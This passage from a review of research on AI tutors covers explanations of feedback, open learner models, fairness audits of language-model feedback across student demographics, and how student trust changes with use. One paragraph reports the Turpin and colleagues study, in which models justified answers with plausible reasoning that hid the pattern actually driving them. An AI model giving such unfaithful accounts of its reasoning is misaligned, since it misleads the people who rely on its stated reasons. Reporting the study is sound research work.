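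The researchers did not check whether students believed the labels, and several students said the supposedly human tutor sounded like an AI, so some real differences between the conditions may have been too weak to detect. Each conversation lasted only about half an hour, which is little time to get to know a human tutor.

### Explaining how the system works

One experiment suggested that a general explanation matters most to people who dislike the result. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec studied an online course in which students graded one another's work and an algorithm adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of the procedure. Adding more detail reduced their trust again. Among students who got the grade they expected, trust did not vary with the amount of information. The system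 graded work rather than tutoring students, and it did not use a language model.

In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 155 students in an introductory computing course to use a GPT-4 grader with or without extra information about it. Students read short programs and explained in plain English what each one did. The grader marked each explanation right or wrong and gave written advice. It responded only to submitted answers, so it was not proactive.

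The control group knew only that an AI was grading them. The other group read that the researchers had tested the grader on real students' answers, that its accuracy was similar to human graders', and that it judged overall meaning rather than searching for keywords. They also read that the grader was occasionally wrong, and that they should reword a rejected answer before considering larger changes. They took a short quiz on this information. Each exercise then showed them how many student answers the researchers had tested the grader on and how often it had been right.

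The informed students agreed more strongly than the control group that the grading was accurate, with averages of 0.90 and 0.59 on a scale from −2 to 2. But they were no more willing to have the grader mark their exams, with averages of 0.78 and 0.84. They were also not significantly more satisfied with it, and the two groups had similar test scores.

The rise in perceived accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Accuracy was the only one of nine survey questions on which answers differed significantly. If the information had no effect and the nine answers were independent, a difference this clear would still appear on at least one question about 22% of the time. The informed students had also just read that the grader was about as accurate as a person, so they may have been repeating that.

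A student might reasonably think a grader more accurate but be no more willing to have it grade her exam. She can't tell from an average accuracy figure whether the grader will misjudge her answer, and she may care more about being able to appeal. In this course, staff already checked automatic grades on exams, which could also explain why both groups were fairly willing. Orgill and colleagues compared the groups as wholes, so they could have missed an effect confined to students with disappointing results, like Kizilcec's.

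General information can still be worth giving when it changes what students do. Orgill and colleagues wrote their statement partly because students in an earlier study had given poor answers, wrongly believing that such a grader only looked for keywords. However, warning students about errors may make them check the wrong cases. In a 2023 experiment described by Orgill and colleagues, T. W. Li, Hsu and others deliberately introduced grading mistakes. Marking wrong answers as correct harmed learning, partly because students seldom suspected these mistakes. A tutor that only comments on errors creates a similar risk, because the algebra student may take its silence as approval. Its general explanation should therefore state that silence doesn't mean her work is correct.

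### Explaining why a hint appeared

The most detailed research on explaining individual messages uses the ACSP applet, a program that teaches students an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems, such as sudoku, in which every value has to obey a set of restrictions. The applet tracks how students use its tools and gives an unrequested hint when it predicts that they will learn little.

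Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Personalized XAI*, explain how it makes this prediction. From the records of 110 earlier students, software found patterns of behaviour typical of those who learned more and those who learned less. Frequently pressing the reset button, for example, was typical of lower learning. Each pattern has a weight, w, that reflects how well it separates the two groups. After every action, the applet calculates a student's score for each group:

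score = (sum of w for the patterns that match the student) / (sum of w for all the group's patterns).

In the researchers' example, the student's behavior matches lower-learning patterns with a total weight of 432 out of 1,383, a score of about 0.31. It matches no higher-learning patterns, so the higher-learning score is 0/376 = 0. The applet therefore predicts lower learning and ranks the possible hints by the weights of the patterns behind them. The hint to use reset less often scores 98, the hint to let the program solve fewer steps automatically scores 87, and the hint to pause longer after small steps scores 18. The student receives the hint about reset.

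Conati and colleagues added a button labelled "Why am I delivered this hint?". It opened a page with the basic reason, which led to up to five other pages, including ones on the score calculation and the ranking. Of the 47 university students in the study who received hints, 30 had this button. Twenty-four used it, and they asked for an explanation of about three quarters of their hints. They mostly read the pages on why they had received a hint, and less often those on how the software had calculated it.

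Students who opened the explanations trusted the hints more than the control group did, found them more helpful and were more interested in having them again. They did not report a significantly better understanding of why the hints appeared. They achieved 49% of the possible improvement in learning, similar to the control group's 45%.

However, the researchers left out the six students who had the button but never pressed it. Some of the six said they didn't need or want the hints, and the control group probably included similar students, who were kept in the comparison. Leaving out the six could have raised the explanation group's average trust even if reading the explanations had no effect. Comparing everyone who had the button with everyone who didn't would have avoided this problem.

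The benefits also seemed to depend on the student. Students who enjoy thinking hard spent more time on the explanations. Less conscientious students tended to learn more with explanations, while more conscientious students tended to learn less. Good readers found the hints less confusing with explanations, but weaker readers tended to find them more confusing, probably because the pages contained a lot of text.

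In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) followed up on these patterns with students who scored low on both conscientiousness and enjoyment of demanding thought. For 20 students, the first page of the explanation opened automatically beside each hint. If they closed it within 27 seconds, a box explained the value of reading it and asked whether they were sure. The other 16 had to press the button to open it, as in the earlier study, and only seven did.

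Students with the automatic explanations looked at them for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds in the other group. They reported a better general understanding of why they received hints, and they made 70% of the possible improvement on the test, compared with 20%. This time, trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The two studies suggest that trust and understanding don't have to rise together, although both were small enough that they could have missed real effects.

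The difference in learning is surprisingly large for such a small change to the screen, and it needs replication. Part of it may come from an unusually weak comparison group. Those 16 students used the same interface as the explanation group in the earlier study. That earlier group made 49% of the possible improvement, though its students were not selected for these traits.

Students also tended to find automatic explanations more distracting and confusing than ones they had opened themselves, although the differences were not significant. They looked at the first few automatic explanations for 5 to 40 seconds, but from the fourth onwards for 5 seconds at most. Seven of the ten students who saw the warning box dismissed it, and four of those seven had already spent longer than the required time on an earlier explanation. Bahel and colleagues suggest switching to explanations on request once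 a student's attention declines.

### Opening the learner model

Explaining a hint tells the learner about one decision, while an open learner model shows her the estimates behind many, such as her estimated skill at expanding brackets. Conati and colleagues cite several small successes with these models. In an algebra tutor, Long and Aleven found positive effects from an open learner model that supported students in assessing their own skills. A preliminary evaluation of a job interview coach suggested that seeing the model helped people improve their interview skills and their view of themselves.

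The evidence on trust is only anecdotal. Students trusted a tutor with an open model more when they couldn't change its assessment, perhaps because an estimate that anyone can edit looks less authoritative. That finding is a poor argument against letting students correct mistakes, as the participants in Fan and colleagues' workshop wanted to do. If the tutor misread the algebra student's handwriting and recorded that she can't multiply negative numbers, her trust in that record is misplaced. A tutor could let her dispute the estimate and then test it with a short problem, so that the correction rests on evidence.

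What a tutor can show also depends on how it works. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) points out that conventional learner models can be traced at least partly to data, such as a sequence of right and wrong answers. A language model alone does not keep a lasting, reliable estimate of what each student knows. If a tutor that relied only on a language model told the algebra student that she had "80% mastery" of brackets, the number might not come from any calculation. Developers can keep a conventional model and use a language model only to put its estimates into words. *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (2025) comes from a German project on explaining learner models this way. The words still need checking against the estimates, since a language model can misreport a correct number.

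### Convincing explanations and true ones

*AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) notes that researchers often describe explainability as a crucial prerequisite for trust. But a tutor's developers should want calibrated trust, and an explanation that makes every comment more convincing doesn't provide it. Such an explanation helps the algebra student if her sign is wrong but harms her if the tutor misread her plus sign.

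*PaperTrail* (2026), a paper about showing people the sources behind AI answers, cites a study in which explanations tended to increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged whether tutors had praised students appropriately, with advice from a language model that was up to 88% accurate. Participants relied on the AI more when it gave written reasons than when it highlighted text. Novices became more accurate overall by following the advice, but they also followed it too often when it was wrong. Experienced tutors, by contrast, often overrode correct advice. The participants were judging teaching rather than learning from a tutor, but a student has even less knowledge with which to catch an error.

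A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a tutor sends 100 comments and 80 are right. Without explanations, students accept 75% of the right comments and reject half of the wrong ones, so they make 60 + 10 = 70 good decisions. With persuasive explanations, they accept 95% of the right comments but also 90% of the wrong ones. They now make 76 + 2 = 78 good decisions, so the explanations seem to help, but students catch only two of the tutor's 20 errors, down from 10. If only 60 of the 100 comments are right, the same explanations reduce good decisions from 45 + 20 = 65 to 57 + 4 = 61.

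The tutor's accuracy affects what an experiment can reveal about its explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which tests several kinds of explanation, points out that if a model is nearly always right, people who believe everything will do well and every explanation will look good. The researchers therefore controlled how often the AI was correct. They also chose questions that participants could reason about but not verify on their own, which is roughly a student's position when a tutor comments on something she is still learning.

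A convincing explanation may also not be faithful, meaning that it may not give the factors that actually produced the decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice with plausible reasoning that left out the pattern. Newer models may behave differently, but the finding shows why developers can't simply ask a tutor for its reasons and show students the reply.

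The ACSP applet avoids this problem because its explanations use the same weights and scores that selected the hint. The explanations are incomplete, however. Conati and colleagues left out the algorithms that found the patterns because these were hard to explain briefly. A faithful explanation can also accompany bad advice. It may be true that the applet sent a hint because a student resets often, but the underlying pattern is a correlation. Earlier students may have reset their work because they were confused, in which case resetting less wouldn't help.

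For a tutor that runs on a language model, software can at least record which trigger fired, what part of the page the model identified and when the message went out, then build the explanation from that record. The record wouldn't show why the model read a mark as a minus sign, so the explanation shouldn't include a reason for that. Developers can also test whether a stated reason is the real one by changing the detail it cites. If the tutor's stated reason for commenting is the algebra student's −6, they can give it the same page with +6. If the tutor still comments but gives a new reason, that suggests something else triggered the comment.

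### What a message could include

For the algebra student, a message with a reason, evidence and a statement of uncertainty might read:

> AI feedback: Could you check the last term in line 2? It looks like −6, which doesn't match −2 × −3. You're seeing this now because you've finished the line and your next steps depend on it. The sign is hard to read in the photo, so the AI may have misread it.

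The evidence is on the student's own page, so she can check it without trusting the tutor. Explaining the timing may also prevent misunderstandings, such as the idea that the tutor thinks she is slow, but it won't always work. In Vu and colleagues' sessions, the tutor was supposed to mention that time was running short before offering more help, yet three students still took an offer of the answer as a sign that it lacked confidence in them.

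The uncertainty in the message is about the handwriting, so she knows what to check. A percentage would be more precise, but it would be useful only if comments given that percentage were right that often. *PaperTrail* cites research in which a simple, permanent disclaimer reduced misplaced reliance, so a general warning can help too. But if every message gives the photo as the reason for doubt, even when the writing is clear, the explanation will be false in those cases and she will probably stop reading it.

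Explaining a comment can also give away more of the solution. For example, mentioning −2 × −3 points to the exact step that went wrong. The tutor could put everything after the comment's first sentence behind a button, but Bahel and colleagues' results suggest that some students would never press it. It could instead show the full message the first few times and then shorten it.

This message is an illustration, and its effect on students is unknown. To test it, researchers could give some students the full message and others only the request to check line 2, and include some pages where the tutor has misread a correct sign. If the explanation works, students who see it will be more likely to correct real errors and less likely to change a correct line, which a higher trust rating alone wouldn't show.

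## Fairness: who gets help and what learners judge fair

The algebra student can check a well-explained comment against her own page, but her page doesn't show whether the tutor catches her classmates' sign errors more often than hers. Fairness usually involves comparisons like this one, and there are several to make.

Fair shares concern how much help each learner gets. Fair procedures concern how the tutor decides, including whether it applies the same rules to everyone, uses accurate information and lets learners correct its mistakes. Respectful treatment concerns the tutor's manner, such as whether it talks down to a student or shows her error to the class. Equal error rates concern how often the tutor fails different groups, either by missing learners who need help or interrupting learners who don't.

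A tutor can meet one of these standards and fail another. If it sends every student five hints per lesson, the shares are equal, but some students get hints they don't need while others run out. If it applies the same rule to every page but misreads some students' handwriting more often, the procedure is consistent and the error rates are unequal. Learners can judge shares, procedures and manner partly from experience, but calculating an error rate requires records from many learners.

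Even accurate predictions can lead to unfair treatment. Porayska-Pomsta, Holmes and Nemorin (2024), in *The Ethics of AI in Education*, distinguish statistical bias, where data misrepresent a population, from legal bias, which breaks anti-discrimination rules, and moral bias, which departs from principles such as equity. Suppose a tutor correctly predicts that students from a poorly funded school will struggle with harder problems, and so never offers them any. The prediction may have no statistical bias, but withholding harder problems helps keep those students behind.

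### Equal treatment and help according to need

Suppose a tutor works with two classes of 100 learners each. In the first class 20 learners need help, and in the second 40 do, because their last teacher skipped the topic. In both classes, the tutor detects 80% of the learners who need help and needlessly interrupts 10% of the rest. The first class gets 16 useful messages and 8 needless ones, for a total of 24. The second class gets 32 useful messages and 6 needless ones, for a total of 38.

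A school that insisted on equal numbers of messages would have to withhold 14 from the class with more need or send 14 extra to the other. Giving everyone the same amount of help therefore conflicts with helping according to need when needs differ. Many students would probably accept unequal amounts during practice, but they may object just before a graded exercise, when a hint can also raise someone's mark.

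Unrequested feedback can distribute help more fairly by reaching students who avoid asking for it, but only if the tutor detects need equally well in all students.

Developers might try to improve recognition by telling the tutor about a student's disability or first language. This can be useful, since a student with dyslexia may want shorter messages, but neither fact shows whether she has made a sign error in line 2. A tutor that responds to a label instead of the evidence in her errors assumes she is like other people with that label.

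### When the tutor is less accurate for one group

Now suppose two groups need help equally often, but the tutor is less accurate for one of them. Groups A and B each have 100 learners, and 20 in each need help. In group A, the tutor detects 80% of those who need help and wrongly interrupts 10% of the rest. In group B, it detects 60% and wrongly interrupts 25%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
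| Needed help and got it | 16 | 12 |
| Needed help and didn't get it | 4 | 8 |
| Got a needless message | 8 | 20 |
| Total messages | 24 | 32 |
| Share of messages that were needed | 67% | 38% |

Group B gets a third more messages but a quarter less help. A school that only counted messages might think the tutor favoured group B. Most of group B's messages are also needless, which gives its learners a good reason to start ignoring messages, and they may then miss the 12 useful ones.

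In 2016 the computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed two tests for unequal errors. Equal opportunity requires that learners who need help have the same chance of getting it in both groups:

P(message | need, group A) = P(message | need, group B).

Equalized odds requires this and also that learners who don't need help have the same chance of a needless message:

P(message | no need, group A) = P(message | no need, group B).

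The tutor fails equal opportunity because its detection rates differ between the groups (80% and 60%). It therefore also fails equalized odds, and would fail it even if the detection rates were equal, because its false-positive rates differ too (10% and 25%).

The developers could lower the threshold for speaking to group B until the tutor detects 80% of need there. Suppose this raises needless interruptions to 40%. Group B would then get 16 useful messages and 32 needless ones, which satisfies equal opportunity but worsens the interruptions. The developers could also reach equalized odds by making the tutor as inaccurate for group A as it is for group B. Four more people in group A would then miss help and 12 more would get needless messages, with no benefit to group B.

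It's better to find out why the tutor is less accurate for group B. Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues list measurement bias and aggregation bias among the causes. Measurement bias can arise when a measurement is less accurate for some groups. Aggregation bias occurs, for example, when developers build a model from neurotypical learners' data and use it with neurodivergent learners. If the software often mistakes group B's plus signs for minus signs, clearer images could reduce both kinds of error.

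Equalized odds also allows the share of messages that were needed to differ between groups. In the two classes with different levels of need, the tutor had identical error rates, but 84% of messages were needed in one class and 67% in the other. The test depends on someone correctly judging who needed help. If teachers underestimate what some students can do alone, they will record needless messages to those students as needed, and the tutor will look more accurate than it is.

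### Feedback that changes with a description of the student

Two learners can also receive the same number of messages, but one may get worse advice. To test for this, researchers give a language model the same work several times and change only the student details it is given.

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, asked four models for feedback on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-grade students. They gave the models either no description of the writer or a one-sentence description, such as "The student has a learning disability designation." For each description, they identified the 20 words that most distinguished its feedback, then measured what share of the feedback those words made up.

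| Description added | Share of feedback made up of its 20 words, with no description | Estimated share with the description |
|---|---|---|
| English language learner | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% |

The increase was 78% for English learners and 180% for Black students. These figures exaggerate the effect because the researchers chose the words from the same feedback in which they then counted them. The words themselves are better evidence. Feedback for supposed English learners focused more on spelling, grammar and vocabulary and less on evidence and reasoning, although the essays were identical. Feedback for supposedly Black students contained more praise, such as "powerful", and fewer words such as "unclear" and "evidence".

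Some English learners may want more comments on grammar, so a change in feedback isn't automatically unfair. But here the extra grammar comments came with fewer comments on the argument, and nothing in the essay justified the change. The study didn't test whether students would have learned less from the altered feedback. Education Week (2026) reports that tools such as MagicSchool commonly use the models in this audit, but that the audit didn't include the newest models.

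Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested six models for gender bias in their feedback on another 600 essays. They changed gendered words in the essays, for example "he" to "she", and measured how much the meaning of the feedback changed. Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback in all six models, with effects of about 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations. Changing female words to male ones had almost no effect. Some of the shift could come from feedback that repeats the changed words, but that should happen in both directions, so it doesn't easily explain the difference.

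When the prompt described the writer, feedback from three of the six models changed, by between 0.2 and 1.2 standard deviations. However, the prompts compared John at a boys' school with Emily at a girls' school, so the school could account for part of the change. Du and colleagues also conclude, on thin evidence, that feedback gave more support for autonomy when the writer was described as male. GPT-4o mini's feedback scored 28.0 for autonomy-supportive language for male writers, 27.1 for female writers and 25.5 when the prompt was neutral, so feedback for female writers also scored above the neutral condition.

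### Differences in teaching, difficulty and marks

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) is the audit closest to tutoring. Five language-model tutors taught mathematics, physics and chemistry to a simulated student, played by the same model each time. Only the tutor received a description of the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income. Another model scored whether the tutor recognised mistakes, avoided giving away the answer, broke the problem into steps, offered a usable next step and corrected errors in a suitable tone.

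Zhao and colleagues compared conversations about the same question using a rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 if the differences favour neither description and 1 or −1 if they all favour the same one. They treated 0.10 or more as large enough to matter in practice. Averaged over the five teaching measures, the largest gaps were 0.28 for first language and 0.22 for immigration, both from a version of DeepSeek-R1 teaching physics. Gaps for gender and income were generally smaller.

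These averages ignore the direction of each gap, so they show that the teaching differed but not which students got the worse teaching. Ignoring direction also prevents chance differences from cancelling out, so some of the smaller gaps may be mostly noise. In mathematics, a tutor trained specifically to teach had a first-language gap of 0.144, compared with 0.069 for the general-purpose model it came from. Training a model to teach better therefore doesn't guarantee that it will teach all students equally well.

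In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave four models 100 student profiles from India and 100 from the United States, combining details such as income, disability, type of college, and race or caste. The models chose or wrote more complex explanations for high-income students than for low-income ones, and the significant effects ranged from 0.21 to 0.81 standard deviations. Disabled students usually got simpler explanations, with a gap of up to 0.38, though one model sometimes gave them more complex ones. Differences by race, caste and gender were mostly not significant. An earlier audit, *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024), similarly found the largest bias for income and disability and the smallest for sex and race.

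Gupta and colleagues found a gap of up to 2.55 American school grades between the most and least privileged profiles, using readability formulas that depend on features such as word and sentence length. A lower grade can therefore mean a clearer explanation rather than less mathematics. But in one of their examples, the model used its limited space for basic definitions when the student was disadvantaged and got further into the solution when the student was privileged. College type is also some evidence of ability, so a model might reasonably use it, but this can't justify the income and disability gaps among students at the Indian Institutes of Technology, who had all passed the same competitive entrance exam.

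AI models can give the same arithmetic different marks when details about the student's family change. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a conference paper from April 2026, compared two sets of answers with the same calculations but different details about family life, such as where the student's mother shopped. Eight models graded each set 30 times. The correct mark for both sets was 67%, since four of six answers were right. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the version with signs of wealth about 10 points more, and GPT-4 Turbo gave it about 2 points more. Five models gave both versions full marks every time, so their marks were equal but wrong. The test used only one pair of answer sets, so the repeated grading shows how consistently the models marked that pair, but not how often the bias would appear in other work.

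These audits measured different things, so a good result on one doesn't rule out a problem on another. Stating a student's race changed the wording of feedback in Tan and colleagues' study, but race had little effect on the difficulty of explanations in Gupta and colleagues'. Removing descriptions of the student from the prompt is sensible but may not be enough. Llama-3.1-8B had the fewest notable gaps in Zhao and colleagues' audit when the prompt stated the student's background, yet its average gap reached 0.205 when the prompt included only names that suggested gender and ethnicity. None of these experiments tested whether a proactive tutor interrupts some groups more often or misses more of their errors. Researchers could test that by giving a tutor the same pages with different names and recording when it gives feedback.

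### What learners rate as fair

Students can rate AI feedback as fair even when it helps them less than a teacher's. In *Teacher, peer, or AI?*, Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 90 University of Zurich students to receive written feedback on a graded assignment from a teacher, another student or a GPT-4 system. All three used the same criteria and template. Students knew the possible sources but not which one had written their feedback, and they could revise the assignment afterwards.

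| Outcome | Teacher | Student | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness, out of 10 | 6.69 | 8.07 | 8.49 |
| Quality of argument after revision, out of 4 | 3.04 | not significantly different from either | 2.59 |

Students rated both AI and peer feedback as significantly fairer than the teacher's, but ratings of usefulness didn't differ significantly. Yet students who got teacher feedback wrote better revised arguments than those who got AI feedback, with a difference of 0.82 standard deviations after adjusting for the quality of the first draft.

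The survey measured fairness with statements such as "I would consider this feedback justified", so it mostly measured whether students accepted the comments. Demanding criticism may seem less justified to a student who thinks the assignment is already good. Consistent with this, the fairness gap disappeared among students with the most constructive attitudes to feedback, and those students gained the most from the teacher's comments. The researchers also suggest that AI and peers may sound more encouraging or less judgemental. A school that chose its feedback by fairness ratings alone could therefore get comments that are easier to accept and less helpful.

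Students may judge feedback differently when they know its source. Riahi, Storozhevykh and Cateté (2026), in *Humanizing AI Grading*, surveyed 27 undergraduates whose teaching assistants had already graded their final programming projects. ChatGPT graded the projects again with the same rubric, and students compared the two sets of feedback. They rated the AI's fairness 4.2 out of 5 on average, but 60% thought the teaching assistants had been fairer and 55% trusted them more.

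These answers are consistent, because a student can think both graders were fair and still prefer one. In the comments, one student found the AI fairer because it pointed to the code where it had deducted points. Another reported that the AI had wrongly marked many of a project's features as missing and given the project 29 out of 68.

Riahi and colleagues' study had few students, and they always saw the assistant's feedback first. The two studies also differed in subject, so we can't attribute the different preferences to whether students knew the source of the feedback. Neither study used a proactive tutor. Students might judge fairness differently when a tutor interrupts them, because they would also have to consider who else it interrupted.

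### Why unequal errors are hard to see

An AI tutor can apply the same procedure to every student and still make more mistakes with some than with others. If it treats every apparent minus sign alike, students whose plus signs resemble minus signs will get more false corrections. The tutor does have some qualities that people associate with impartiality, which are advantages over a teacher who has favourites. It has no friends in the class, doesn't get tired and can apply the same criteria to everyone.

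A pleasant tone can also hide the problem. In Tan and colleagues' audit, students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female or learning-disabled tended to receive more praise and less criticism. A student who saw only this feedback could easily think it generous, because she would never see the criticism she would have received if she had been described differently.

Missed help is even harder to notice. If the tutor overlooks the algebra student's sign error, nothing appears on her screen. She may not know she made an error, and she can't tell whether the tutor would have flagged it for a student in another group. Asking one neighbour won't tell her either, because the neighbour may have made a different error or written more clearly.

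Even complete records from one school may cover too few learners to detect a gap in who gets help. In the example of groups A and B, 16 of 20 learners who needed help got it in one group and 12 of 20 in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, researchers would need about 80 learners who need help in each group, or about 400 learners per group if one in five needs help. The gap in needless messages is easier to detect because far more learners don't need help.

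Privacy International's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* reports that Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, compared AI-generated plans for students with names typical of Black and white Americans. Plans for students with typically white names focused on calming the situation, while those for students with typically Black names recommended "immediate" responses. A teacher who asked for only one plan would have had nothing to compare it with. The companies that make the tools said they couldn't reproduce the results.

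Students can feel a loss of control or privacy themselves, but unequal treatment of groups becomes visible only when someone combines many students' records. This may partly explain why fairness ranked near the bottom of the six concerns in Han and colleagues' survey.

### What appeals can and cannot repair

Appeals work best for mistakes a learner can see. If the tutor misreads the algebra student's plus sign, she can point to it, and the tutor can withdraw its comment and correct her learner model. For practice work, a button to reject the comment may be enough. A disputed mark needs a person with the authority to change it. The students who got 29 out of 68 could show that person the features the AI had marked as missing.

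An appeal can't undo an interruption or give back time lost during an exam. It also does little for learners the tutor overlooked. If all 20 learners in group B who got needless messages appeal successfully, their records will be correct, but the eight learners who needed help and didn't get it will still be without it.

Some learners may also be less likely to appeal, since the obstacles that keep them from asking for help can also keep them from complaining. If confident students appeal more often, the resulting corrections could widen the gap between groups. Riahi and colleagues recommend that teachers oversee AI grading and be able to change it, but they didn't test who would appeal or how appealing would affect students' views of fairness.

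Human reviewers can be biased too. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers gave minority students too much praise and too little useful criticism. Reviewers may also accept the AI's verdict because of automation bias. When checking marks, a reviewer could first judge the work without seeing the verdict or a description of the student, although the work itself may still contain clues about the student.

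Appeals can help reduce differences between groups if developers use them to find a common cause. Ten complaints about misread plus signs may reveal a fault that affects hundreds of students. But few complaints from a group may mean that its members don't notice the tutor's mistakes or don't expect anyone to listen. Schools therefore also need to check a random sample of work, including pages on which the tutor gave no feedback, and compare how often it missed students' errors in each group.

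That check requires information about students' backgrounds, which conflicts with the aim of collecting less data. A school could keep this information separate from the tutor and give it only to the people who check for unequal errors. The tutor then couldn't use it to change its feedback, though it might still infer a student's background from a name or a piece of writing.

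## How trust forms and changes with use

A learner must decide how much to rely on a tutor long before anyone has calculated its error rates. At first she can judge it only by her general attitude to tutoring software, what others have told her about it, and how its messages sound. After some weeks she can also judge it by its record. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* distinguishes dispositional trust (a general tendency to trust), situational trust (which depends on the circumstances) and learned trust (which comes from experience).

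### Trust before the first message

Students judge a new tutor partly by their experience with other tools. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (Feng, Tian and Zhao, 2026) describes a mathematics tutor built for Chinese students preparing for the Zhongkao, the entrance exam for senior high school. One eighth-grader interviewed beforehand was sceptical of AI in science subjects because other tools had made things up or misread diagrams. A person's general tendency to trust automation can also still matter after they have used a tool for some time. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people's trust in an automated aid after 40 trials was related to how reliable it had been and to how inclined they were to trust automation in general.

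Schools endorse a tutor by adopting it, and teachers by demonstrating it in class. This endorsement is good evidence that the tutor deserves trust if the school has tested it on work like its students', but weak evidence if the school only bought a licence. Teachers may also misjudge how much their endorsement influences students, since the German teachers and students disagreed about whom students trust more.

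A tutor's manner also affects trust. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism* cites research linking quick responses and human-like qualities to students' trust in conversational AI. But friendliness can backfire. Vu and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Lipnevich and Smith in which some people discounted praise they thought came from a computer, because they assumed it praised everyone alike. An AI label can also raise or lower trust. A warm tone doesn't show that the tutor can distinguish the algebra student's plus sign from a minus sign.

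Early trust can fall quickly once people see a system at work. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, 54 student radiographers rated their trust in AI at an average of 4.1 out of five before they saw any of its feedback on medical images. The 44 who answered at the end averaged 3.4. The ten who dropped out can't account for the whole fall, because even if they had all started at 5, the other 44 would have started at an average of about 3.9. The system was a diagnostic aid, so the size of the drop may not carry over to tutors.

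### Accuracy, timing and fit with the curriculum

The review *The psychology of learning with generative AI in foreign language education* found that learners' trust grew out of how useful, responsive and reliable they found an AI, how well it fit the context and how much it helped them learn. Only eight of the studies it covered dealt with trust, but Feng and colleagues' field test shows how several of these qualities affect trust in practice. Twelve students used an AI tutor for homework over 12 days. The tutor was reactive, since students had to photograph a problem to get a solution.

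Some mistakes damaged trust before students had read any explanation. One student framed question 5 on a worksheet, but the tutor solved question 4. Slow responses also discouraged students. A solution took 32 seconds on average, and some students switched to another activity after 20 or 30 seconds without useful text.

More surprisingly, the tutor gave correct solutions that students couldn't use. When an early version used cotangents in a geometry problem, one student lost confidence in it. Another rejected a solution based on vectors until someone asked the tutor for a junior-high method. In the field test, a student who noticed a high-school technique said, "After I saw that I had not learned it, I stopped reading." This was sensible, because students can lose marks for working that uses methods outside the syllabus.

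The algebra student could face the same problem. A tutor might tell her to subtract 5 from both sides of 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1 and divide by −2, which gives x − 3 = 2 without expanding the bracket. This method is correct and shorter, but if her class is practising expansion, it doesn't help her with the skill her teacher will test. She could reasonably trust the tutor's mathematics and still ignore its advice. Feng and colleagues responded by limiting solutions to the junior-high syllabus and labelling the topics each one used. They found that typing a request for a different method was too much effort for students under homework pressure. A proactive tutor needs the syllabus even more, because it gives feedback before the student can say what she has learned.

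A student may come to trust a tutor's corrections but not the timing of its unrequested messages, so a single trust rating could hide a problem that developers can fix. One calculus learner in a study by Kotalwar and colleagues wanted more unrequested help, but "not too much more because you still want to feel" involved in solving the problem. That learner might trust the tutor's timing less if the messages became more frequent, even if all of them were correct.

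### An illustration of how trust updates

The following example uses invented numbers and a simple version of the model in Guo and Yang's *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), which treats trust as a running count of successes and failures.

Suppose a learner starts as if a tutor had already sent her four good messages and one bad one. She expects 4/5, or 0.80, of its messages to be good, but the true figure is 0.60. The tutor then sends her ten messages, six good and four bad. Her count is now ten good and five bad, so her estimate falls to 10/15, or 0.67.

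People often react more strongly to a failure than to a success. If each new bad message counts as two failures, the four bad messages add eight, and her estimate falls to 10/(10 + 9), or 0.53.

*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) defines overtrust as confidence that a system doesn't warrant, and undertrust as rejection of a reliable system. Against the true value of 0.60, an estimate of 0.67 is mild overtrust and an estimate of 0.53 is mild undertrust, even though the learner has seen the same ten messages in both cases.

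| Messages seen | Estimate if bad messages count once | Estimate if bad messages count double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 (6 good, 4 bad) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 100 (60 good, 40 bad) | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Long run | 0.60 | 0.43 |

If the tutor's reliability is r and a bad message counts k times as much as a good one, the estimate approaches

r/(r + k(1 − r)).

With r = 0.60 and k = 2, this is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43. More experience therefore corrects overtrust in a learner who counts good and bad messages equally, but deepens undertrust in one who counts bad messages double. Early errors also lower the estimate most. A bad first message that counts once lowers it from 0.80 to 0.67, while one more bad message after the first hundred lowers it by less than 0.01.

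Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who each completed 100 rounds of a simulated surveillance task with four drones that reported possible threats. The model predicted people's trust with a typical error of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and failures usually affected trust more than successes did. But some people's trust swung widely, and four people almost always reported very low trust whatever the drones did. Some students might likewise never trust a tutor, even one with a good record.

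The model assumes that people find out at once whether the system was right, but students often can't. If the learner in the example mistakes two of the four bad messages for good ones, she counts eight good and two bad, and her estimate stays at 0.80. Her count also leaves out any errors that a proactive tutor fails to mention.

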